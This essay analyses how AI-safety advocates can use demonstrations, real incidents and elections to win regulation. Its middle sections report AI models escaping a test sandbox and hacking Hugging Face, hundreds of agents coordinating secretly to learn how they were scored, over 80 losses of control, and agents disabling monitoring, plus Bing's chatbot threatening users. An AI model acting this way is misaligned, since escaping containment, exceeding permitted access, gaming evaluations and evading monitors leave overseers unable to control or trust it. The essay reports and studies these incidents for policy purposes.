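A campaign should begin with what its intended audience doubts. If officials think a danger is physically impossible, they need to see a real system demonstrate it, preferably in person, where they can ask for changes and watch what happens. A film is better for correcting a wrong picture, as *Slaughterbots* did for the idea that autonomous weapons would look like Terminators. Neither will do much to persuade officials who accept the danger but think their country gains from it.

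Russell came to a similar view about his own opponents, writing that stating one's position more energetically is unhelpful when the other side has all the power. In late 2019 he joined a small meeting at the physicist Max Tegmark's house in Boston, with military and diplomatic experts on both sides of the argument. They discussed a narrower ban that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload, ruling out the small weapons suitable for swarms but letting major powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell thought this was worse than a full ban, and it did not become law, but it addressed the interests of the governments that were blocking a full ban.

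Demonstrations that would help an attacker are better done in private. Anthropic gave Mythos to companies that could repair software before it said much about particular flaws. But outsiders can't check a claim made in secret, and a company alone with officials can frighten them into rules that suit the company. Inviting an independent specialist or a critic would reduce both problems. The public can have a general account later, without the details needed to repeat the attack.

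The set-up belongs in the same paragraph as the result, because few people read further. An honest summary gives the instructions, the number of attempts, how many produced the behaviour, and what the humans did to help. If the company and the emails are fictional, the headline should make this clear. A video that begins with "in a test" may lose some viewers, but it leaves much less for a hostile journalist to reveal. Mistakes will still happen, and Anthropic dealt with those in its Mythos system card well by listing the corrections at the front. The day after publication, it removed a quotation that came from a different model and fixed its account of an outside group's findings.

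The people who stage a demonstration should not be the only ones to check it. An independent team can rerun the test and look for more mundane explanations, as the DeepMind researchers did with Palisade's. This is best done before publication, since a correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the claim. Campaigners can also ask sceptics to write down beforehand what they expect the system to do and what result would change their minds. Byrnes similarly recommended accompanying a demonstration with quotations from real people whose claims it disproves. Written predictions make it harder for sceptics to say afterwards that the result was obvious, and if a sceptic's prediction is right, the campaign learns not to use that demonstration.

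## Using the attention that a real AI incident brings

A real incident is harder to dismiss as staged than even the best demonstration. But advocates can't choose when it happens or what it reveals, and in the first days they usually know less about it than the company responsible. Research on earlier disasters suggests that how well advocates can use the attention depends heavily on what they did beforehand.

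### Why some disasters change the agenda

The main theory of focusing events comes from Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, which compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland, a political scientist, counts an event as focusing if it meets five conditions:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
- It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible.
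- The harm falls, or could fall, mainly on one area or one community of interest.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

The timing of the news matters because a company or agency that learns of a problem first can prepare its explanation, or quietly fix the problem, before anyone asks for a law.

An event can meet all five conditions and still change little. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, but that the results also depend on who is already active there. Groups that want change try to expand the issue by presenting the event as a symptom of a wider failure, while opponents try to contain it, for instance by calling the event a freak accident that the people in charge are already dealing with.

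Earthquakes and hurricanes can do similar damage, but Congress discussed them differently. A federal programme had supported American earthquake scientists and engineers since 1977, so after an earthquake they could tell Congress how to reduce the harm from the next one. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief.

One of Birkland's cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade without agreeing on a comprehensive law. It had created a trust fund for spills in 1986 but had not authorised anyone to collect or spend the money. The Oil Pollution Act passed its final votes 99 to 0 in the Senate and 360 to 0 in the House, and became law less than 17 months after the spill. It allowed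 up to $1 billion from the fund to be spent on each spill and began to phase out single-hulled tankers. Pictures of oil-covered seabirds surely helped, but Congress could act that quickly partly because it had years of drafts to work from.

Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one for AI. Birkland describes its politics as polarised. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the industry and its opponents were already organised. Little of the harm was visible, and each side could interpret the accident to fit its existing beliefs.

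### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023. Within days it was insulting and threatening some of its users. In a conversation that the *New York Times* published on 16 February, it told the columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. Because the strange behaviour tended to appear in long conversations, this stopped most of it.

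*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay on LessWrong, treats the episode as an opportunity that people worried about AI should have been ready for. Its author looks forward to the next scare because scares make people reconsider, and cites two sceptics who did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had become more concerned about AI's dangers, particularly because OpenAI and Microsoft had released products so fast that Google felt pressure to rush out its own. Russ Roberts, whose podcast *EconTalk* has an older and more conservative audience, seemed largely persuaded after an interview about extinction.

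Two people are not much evidence, as the author more or less admits, and Roberts may have been influenced less by the chatbot than by the long, patient explanation he had just heard from his guest. The essay's advice is better supported than its optimism. It warns that about half of the public became more sceptical of human-caused climate change as the evidence for it grew, and that forceful argument could polarise opinion on AI in the same way. It advises advocates to respect their listeners, give them time to think, and avoid claims of near-certainty, which make a speaker sound foolish to anyone who does not share the assumptions behind them.

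Bing's chatbot was a weak focusing event by Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and everyone learned of it at the same time, but it did almost no harm and had no identifiable group of victims. Microsoft could also remove the problem from public view within a day. No bill was ready either. The open letter asking for a six-month pause came out more than a month later, when people already had a newer reason to worry, the release of GPT-4.

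### The attack on Hugging Face, July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company nobody had told them to attack. The public learned about this in stages.

- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
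- **20 July:** Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it. The story was international news by the next day.
- **23–24 July:** OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions. A day later, with AI executives demanding details, the company promised a technical report but gave no date, as Fortune (2026) reported.
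- **28–29 July:** Hugging Face published a 23-page report. OpenAI revealed that the models had also got into accounts on four other services, and announced that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour.
- **30–31 July:** Anthropic reported that its models had also broken out of tests and gained access to other systems, on three occasions. Dozens of public interest groups and academics asked Congress to investigate OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.
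- **26 August:** METR published its assessment. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.
- **9 September:** Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation with a six-page letter to OpenAI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a separate letter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.
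- **October:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena.
- **16 November:** Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance.
- **3 December:** The Senate Banking Committee questioned the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, about how the company's chips were reaching China, a different AI scandal that by then had senators of both parties angry.

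### How well the attack fits Birkland's conditions

The attack lasted only about two and a half days, and OpenAI's announcement was sudden. Hugging Face had seen nothing like it before, but such incidents became less rare as the year went on. Anthropic and Meta reported breaches by their own agents, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* relays Bonta's claim that OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Repetition makes each incident less newsworthy but strengthens the case for a general rule, because a company can no longer call the problem a freak accident.

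The attack did little harm and was important for what it suggested about more capable systems. Birkland's definition allows for such potential harm, but it is harder to photograph than an oil spill. The victim, Hugging Face, also showed little interest in a political fight. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that he saw no malicious intent and contributed a friendly quotation to OpenAI's announcement. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he asked OpenAI, rather than legislators, for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and the release of details for others in the industry to study. By September Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, was buying his company. The attack left no group of victims like the fishermen who lost their income after the Alaskan spill.

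The attack least meets the criterion that policymakers and the public learn of an event at the same time. Both heard the first announcement together, but OpenAI held most of the evidence and released it over months. It had made public only 27 of the 80 or more losses of control, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article that relays NBC News. Engagious' August groups also showed that many people had heard nothing about the attack.

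Both sides then did what Birkland would expect. The coalition that wrote to Congress tried to expand the issue, calling the attack "a historic inflection point" and blaming the lack of enforceable standards. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* made the case for containing the issue, arguing that the lasting lessons were old ones, such as isolating whatever runs untrusted code and limiting what a stolen password gives access to. Security specialists may well be right about the remedy, but one of the best-funded AI companies in the world had still failed to apply these familiar precautions well enough, which can be a reason to make them compulsory.

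OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit may help its critics. Its spokesman told CBS News that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This is a reasonable defence in court, but it is also close to the argument for regulating the whole industry.

### What the attack changed

Official inquiries are the clearest result. Hawley's letter is about the attack, and Bonta's office began investigating because of it (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI would have faced some legal trouble anyway, because at least eight states were already suing it over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). But while those cases concern what ChatGPT says to its users, Bonta's is about how the company tests models that it may never release,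 which is much closer to what people who fear loss of control want governments to supervise.

The fines in Bonta's suit could be trivial. He asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If he won and the court counted each of 80 incidents once, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 between them, though counting every misled customer could make the sum far larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models or to give up profits would matter more.

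OpenAI also changed its conduct. It deactivated the unreleased model involved, tightened controls in ways that slowed its research somewhat, and let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company, and METR took no payment. OpenAI had commercial reasons to do some of this even without public attention. Pressure probably had more influence on how much it published, since it promised a report while executives and journalists were demanding one. The changes did not solve the problem. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

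Press coverage came in several waves, and the later ones followed new documents. Hawley's letter, for example, came two weeks after METR's assessment and cited its findings. Without that assessment, coverage might have ended in August, with the incident treated as an odd accident at a software company.

The attack did not noticeably raise the share of voters who feared that AI could get out of control. Lawmakers of both parties cited it in support of bills, but the Trump administration's policy still relied on voluntary commitments. By December, Congress was also busy with Nvidia. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) describes three consecutive days of testimony from the company. The scandal involved China as a clear villain, Huang's acknowledged affair with a businesswoman, and a fall of more than $1.3 trillion in Nvidia's value, so it unsurprisingly drew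 more attention than a five-month-old breach.

The election may bring attention back to the attack. FedScoop suggested in the summer that the coalition's letter could preview what Democrats would investigate if they won a chamber, and they then won the Senate. But according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*, Chuck Schumer, their choice for majority leader, was talking about Huang when he promised that "today is just the start". Advocates who want hearings on OpenAI will therefore have to ask for them.

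### Before an incident

The most useful thing an advocate can prepare is a written proposal short enough for a legislator's staff to read in one sitting, with draft legal text for those who want more. Since nobody knows what the next incident will be, a group might prepare separate versions for an AI system escaping its test environment, a cyberattack by criminals using AI, and a released product that injures someone. Each version should explain which rule would have made the incident less likely or less harmful. A group with only one proposal will be tempted to use it for every incident, and reporters will notice when it doesn't fit.

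Spokespeople need to be ready too. For an incident like the July attack, a campaign needs someone who can explain a sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test software, without jargon or mistakes. It also needs someone whom conservatives will listen to, and ideally someone who has worked at an AI company. Spokespeople should practise answering hostile questions, including "Isn't this science fiction?" The group should decide in advance who approves statements, because an incident may well happen outside working hours. Partner organisations can also agree on a common first request, so that they don't each send Congress a different demand.

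### After an incident

Reporters want comments on the first day, when information is least reliable. Accounts of the July attack, for example, changed in several important ways.

| Question | Early account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Unknown (16 July) | OpenAI's models under test (21 July) |
| How many agents? | "An AI agent" in much of the July coverage | About 700 in the attack (26 August) |
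| Why? | To obtain the solutions to a test (21 July) | Mainly to understand how the scoring worked (26 August) |
| Whose data? | Some internal datasets, with customer data still under review (16 July) | Five customer datasets |
| How often? | One unprecedented incident (21 July) | More than 80 losses of control in testing (16 November) |

Someone who blamed a foreign government on 17 July would have looked foolish four days later. OpenAI's claim that the AI had simply stolen the answers to a test was safer to repeat, but METR's assessment undermined that too. The case for regulation is at least as strong after the correction, since agents that try together to learn how to fool their examiners are, if anything, more worrying than agents that steal answers. But an advocate who had built a campaign around the stolen answers would have had to explain the change.

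Even careful advocates can go beyond the evidence. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, wrote that OpenAI had intentionally not enabled the safeguards meant to contain the system. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its released models from helping with hacking, so that it could measure what the models could do. The sandbox meant to contain them was in place but failed. Branch's main argument, that a company should not make such decisions alone, does not depend on this claim. Hawley likewise wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, but METR had not determined in its assessment when the company found out.

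The figure of 80 incidents will probably cause advocates the most trouble. These are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents, not confirmed cyberattacks. If an advocate calls them attacks, OpenAI can easily correct the claim, and the correction may get more coverage than the incidents.

A first statement can avoid most of these mistakes by naming the source of each fact, acknowledging what is still unknown, and not speculating about motives. It can still demand that the company preserve its records and let independent investigators publish what they find, which is reasonable whatever the facts turn out to be. An investigation would also help the campaign later by giving reporters and committees new findings, as METR's assessment did. The full proposal can go to legislators immediately, but the public argument for it will be stronger once there is a report to cite. A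 campaign should therefore keep some money and staff time for the second and third months.

Advocates also have to choose how to interpret the incident. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety. A London marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak expected rapid AI progress to end in a loss of human control. A group that shares his fear could present the attack as an early sign of that loss. Both interpretations can be true, and Bonta's is easier to prove in court. But it implies that a more careful company could safely build the same systems, which people who want a halt don't believe. They can support his lawsuit and say openly where they disagree with him.

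### Is it reckless to wait for a disaster?

One objection to hoping for the next AI scare is that it gambles with other people's safety. An incident large enough to force a law might kill people, and if the worst fears about AI are right, it could come too late for any law to help. Disasters also don't reliably lead to good laws. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy fields. The laws that follow them tend to address the last disaster. The double hulls required on oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez* spill did nothing to prevent the *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010, which came from an undersea well and released more than ten times as much oil.

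This is a decisive objection to waiting for an incident, but not to preparing for one. A group that drafts a bill, trains its spokespeople and gets to know committee staff can start lobbying immediately, and will be ready if an incident happens before the lobbying succeeds. The two strategies lead to different choices when a modest safety measure is available now. An advocate who opposes it in the hope that a disaster will bring something stronger is accepting avoidable harm for a doubtful political gain. Somebody who found a dangerous flaw and kept quiet so that it would cause an incident would be partly responsible for the result.

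### Is it exploitation?

Critics can also accuse advocates of using other people's misfortune to promote what they wanted all along. The accusation is partly fair, since a proposal that is ready when an incident happens must have been written beforehand. But the same was true of the oil spill bills, and few people now think Congress was wrong to take them up after the spill in Alaska. Companies use incidents as well. OpenAI used its announcement of the attack to encourage security teams to apply for access to its models, and Delangue, quoted in the announcement, argued for open AI development, which is his company's business.

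Whether an advocate is exploiting an incident depends mostly on whether the proposal is relevant to it. A rule on how companies isolate and monitor models during testing addresses the July attack, but an age limit for chatbots does not, even if it is a good idea. An emergency shutdown rule falls in between, because it might have ended the attack sooner, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised what was happening, and an honest advocate would say so.

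The objection is much more serious when a person has died. Hugging Face had lawyers and could speak for itself, but a grieving family may not want a stranger to use their child's death as an argument. Advocates should ask the family before using the child's name, accept a refusal, and let relatives who want to campaign decide for themselves what to say.

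## Turning attention into law

Public attention helps advocates of regulation only if a government then acts. Since 2023, governments have responded to alarm about AI with laws, orders, summits and voluntary promises, though sometimes they have done nothing. A government that acts soon after an alarm may also have had other reasons. A causal link is more plausible when the new rule addresses what alarmed people, someone involved confirms that the alarm mattered, and the other likely causes seem too weak to have been sufficient.

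| Attention | Government action | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters, March and May 2023 | UK announces a summit (June 2023), then holds it and opens an AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Fairly strong for the summit, weaker for the institute |
| ChatGPT and the open letters, 2023 | President Biden's executive order (30 October 2023) | Moderate |
| Dispute over California's SB 1047, August–September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes it (29 September 2024) | Attention did not secure the law |
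| Campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws, May–June 2025 | Senate removes the moratorium, 99 to 1 (1 July 2025) | Strong for organised lobbying, weak for the wider public |
| No obvious peak | Newsom signs California's SB 53 (29 September 2025) | Weak |
| General unease about AI, early 2026 | Utah's frontier AI bill dies; Colorado weakens its AI Act (14 May 2026) | None, since both went the other way |
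| Anthropic's Mythos announcement, April 2026 | President Trump's executive order on advanced models (2 June 2026) | Fairly strong |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026, and industry warnings, September 2026 | Voluntary White House accord (29 September 2026) | Fairly strong |
| Opposition to data centres, 2026 | Over 40 local ballot measures (3 November 2026) | Very strong |
| Nvidia scandal, from 29 October 2026 | Federal rule on renting restricted chips abroad (16 November 2026) | Fairly strong |

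### Britain and the White House in 2023

In a March 2023 white paper, the British government treated existential risk from AI as unlikely and gave it almost no space. In June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a global summit on AI safety. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" at the time, just after the extinction statement. The summit was about the same danger as the statement, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The statement had less influence on the creation of the AI Safety Institute, because the institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had already announced.

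British voters had little to do with the summit. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* said the electorate was unlikely to notice it much, and that the effort behind it suggested a prime minister thinking about his legacy. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the week before the statement came out. The alarm seems to have influenced him directly, rather than through concern about votes. He responded with a conference and an institute that had no legal power over companies.

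Biden's order went further, since it required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that if Biden had not been concerned already, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The Independent also lists two meetings with his science advisers and discussions at two cabinet meetings as influences. The letters probably helped to make AI urgent, but with so many other influences, it is impossible to say whether the order would have existed without them.

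### California's two bills

SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. It became a national story, with Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supporting it and OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi opposing it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. In the month before the veto, he had signed 17 other AI bills, including several on election deepfakes and digital copies of actors.

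A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, with much less public argument. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, but it leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown and liability rules. During that year, a group of experts he had appointed recommended transparency in a report, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. This looks like Kingdon's "softening". The fight of 2024 may still have contributed by committing Newsom to do something. But if public attention had decided the outcome, the stronger bill should have become law in 2024, when attention was greater.

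### The 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They put it in a budget bill and tied it to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a shorter version, then decided it would not protect children and musicians well enough and moved to delete the provision. Only one senator voted to keep it.

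The margin of the vote exaggerates the strength of opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for it, voted to delete it once he had lost, and others surely did the same. The vote also came in the middle of the night, during a marathon session on a budget that most people knew for other reasons. Opposition came mainly from state officials defending their own powers and from groups worried about children and copyright.

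The vote did not settle the matter, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and again used broadband money as leverage. Colorado then replaced its broad AI Act of 2024 with a weaker law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. When few voters are watching, a letter to one legislator can be enough to stop a bill. Utah's bill on frontier AI had already failed by the time Colorado acted. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it cleared a House committee without dissent and died in the state's Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader.

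### Two White House responses in 2026

Trump's June 2026 order came less than two months after the alarm over Mythos and addressed the same worry, AI-enabled cyberattacks. It also shows how industry can weaken a measure while the alarm is still fresh. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier. PPC Land relays a consultant's account that he did so after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks. The earlier draft gave the government 90 days with advanced models before release, and the final version gave it 30. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) says the order "asks for" the month of access.

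The September accord has a similar history. In mid-September, after industry leaders had called for a slower pace, Trump was still dismissing the issue as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and the president were summoning AI leaders to the White House, and two weeks later Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers. Companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, let an outside auditor assess them, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. They are specifically asked to make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. That wording comes close to describing the attack on Hugging Face and is the best evidence that the attack influenced the accord.

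*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and the accord does not name an auditor or a common method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Campaigners could count the accord as progress, because companies that break a public promise are easier to criticise. It could also close the policy window, since legislators who don't want to act can now say somebody already has.

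### Why Congress did not act before the midterms

By September 2026 Congress had many proposals for regulating AI. The most developed, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports from large developers. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws.

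None of these bills had enough support. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan, and that some members saw no need for Congress to act. On the same day, with warnings about AI all over the news, Republican senators met for their weekly policy lunch, and several of them said the group did not discuss AI regulation in depth. Republicans mostly wanted preemption, a federal law that would replace state laws. Many Democrats and safety advocates would accept it only if the federal standard was strong.

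The midterms also left Congress too little time to act. In mid-September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a short bill requiring a "kill switch", told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Two weeks later Cruz and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, confirmed that their committee would not act in time (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised and proposals existed, but they were still too new to have gained acceptance, and the political will to pass one was missing. Only about ten weeks had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and even the law that followed the Alaskan oil spill took almost 17 months.

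### What voters did to data centres

Voters acted faster on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, with voters favouring new limits or requirements in 40. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy's count of 44 approved measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives Ballotpedia's figure for the whole year, in which 46 of the 47 measures decided went the same way. The counts differ in which measures they include, but all have the same single exception, the tiny town of Harwood, North Dakota.

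Many of the measures against data centres that voters approved in the midterms apply only above a threshold, such as 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or only for a period, such as 180 days, according to National Law Review. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says that, apart from Harwood, voters either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. The result is still remarkable if, as the group Data Center Resistance estimates, the industry outspent the campaigns by about 100 to 1. An organiser who knocked on doors in Florida told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

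People objected to electricity costs and to large buildings near their homes, and these measures limit electricity and large buildings. None of them requires anyone to test a model or report an escape. A company can still train the same system in another county. National Law Review expects existing data centres to become more valuable because competitors will find it harder to build.

More than half of the data centre measures began as citizens' initiatives, which let voters decide without waiting for a politician. Congress has no such procedure, and this surely explains much of the difference in speed. But federal politicians also responded to the particular harm in the news. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on construction permits that includes measures to protect people's electricity bills from the cost of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's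 *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, the Nvidia scandal. On 29 October, the press reported that American intelligence officials considered a woman close to the company's chief executive to be a Chinese asset. Within three weeks, the Commerce Department had issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and could draw on several existing chip bills. The resulting rules dealt only with China and chips, even though Nvidia's products also train the models that people fear losing control of.

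Public attention to a harm therefore tends to produce rules on that harm. There are exceptions, such as SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk though no catastrophe prompted it, and Biden's executive order, which covered much more than any single public concern. But a group that wants rules on frontier models shouldn't expect to get them from anger about electricity prices.

### What the new Congress can pass

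Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This gives them control of committees, hearings and subpoenas from January 2027, but not of legislation. Under the Senate's filibuster rule, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

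Democrats also disagree with one another. Some want a federal agency to set safety standards, and others want AI companies to need a licence similar to a bank's charter. Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would please the safety advocates who disliked the original, but it could lose some of the Republican votes it needs.

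National Law Review expects oversight to come before legislation, and children's online safety and chip exports to be the areas most likely to produce new laws. Comprehensive legislation may have to wait for another major incident. Meanwhile, House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Companies can ignore the request, but doing so is harder because these Democrats are about to gain subpoena power.

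Some advocates are more hopeful. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press in December that she saw "real dealmaking potential", partly because state laws are putting pressure on Congress. The report, published by CityNews as *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), also describes a new group, Irreplaceable, which has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Requirements for incident reports and audits have a realistic chance of becoming law before Trump leaves office in January 2029, especially as part of a bill that must pass anyway, such as the defence bill. A halt would need his signature or a two-thirds majority in Congress, and nothing in the election makes either likely.

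### Money against attention

The AI industry's best-known response to public pressure was to spend on elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections. Its rival Public First, which wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's backing, spent more than $63 million. Both figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, opposed industry-backed candidates.

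*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) covers the largest contests. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) cover several others.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
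| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican); Guardrails Alliance spent against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: over $500,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Buckhout lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | Public First: over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
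| California, House seat | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: over $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), in the primary | Moskowitz won |

At least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%), but these overall rates are misleading because Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. This doesn't prove that the money backfired, because much of it went to Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, and the count mixes two industries.

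The Bores race is the best test of whether the industry can intimidate legislators, because Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, who said that Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". Bores lost even though his allies had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry replaced one advocate of regulation with another. Leading the Future also lost support over the fight. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation after the company's employees protested, and another major donor later distanced himself from the group.

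Money doesn't reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulation. Graham's opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and advertising could not remove the label. An advocacy group's poll, reported by Common Dreams, found that most voters in three states would think less of a candidate who took money from AI super PACs. Public First ought to worry about this too, since it also depends on an AI company.

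The industry still has an advantage after the election, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Forty-one senators friendly to the industry could therefore block a bill without having to win an argument in public.

### The China argument

Speaker Johnson told reporters in September that a moratorium on AI development was out of the question "because then we will lose our edge to China". This is a serious objection to an American halt, because if Chinese companies continued, the danger might remain while American influence over it shrank. Supporters of a pause mostly accept this, which is why they ask for a treaty.

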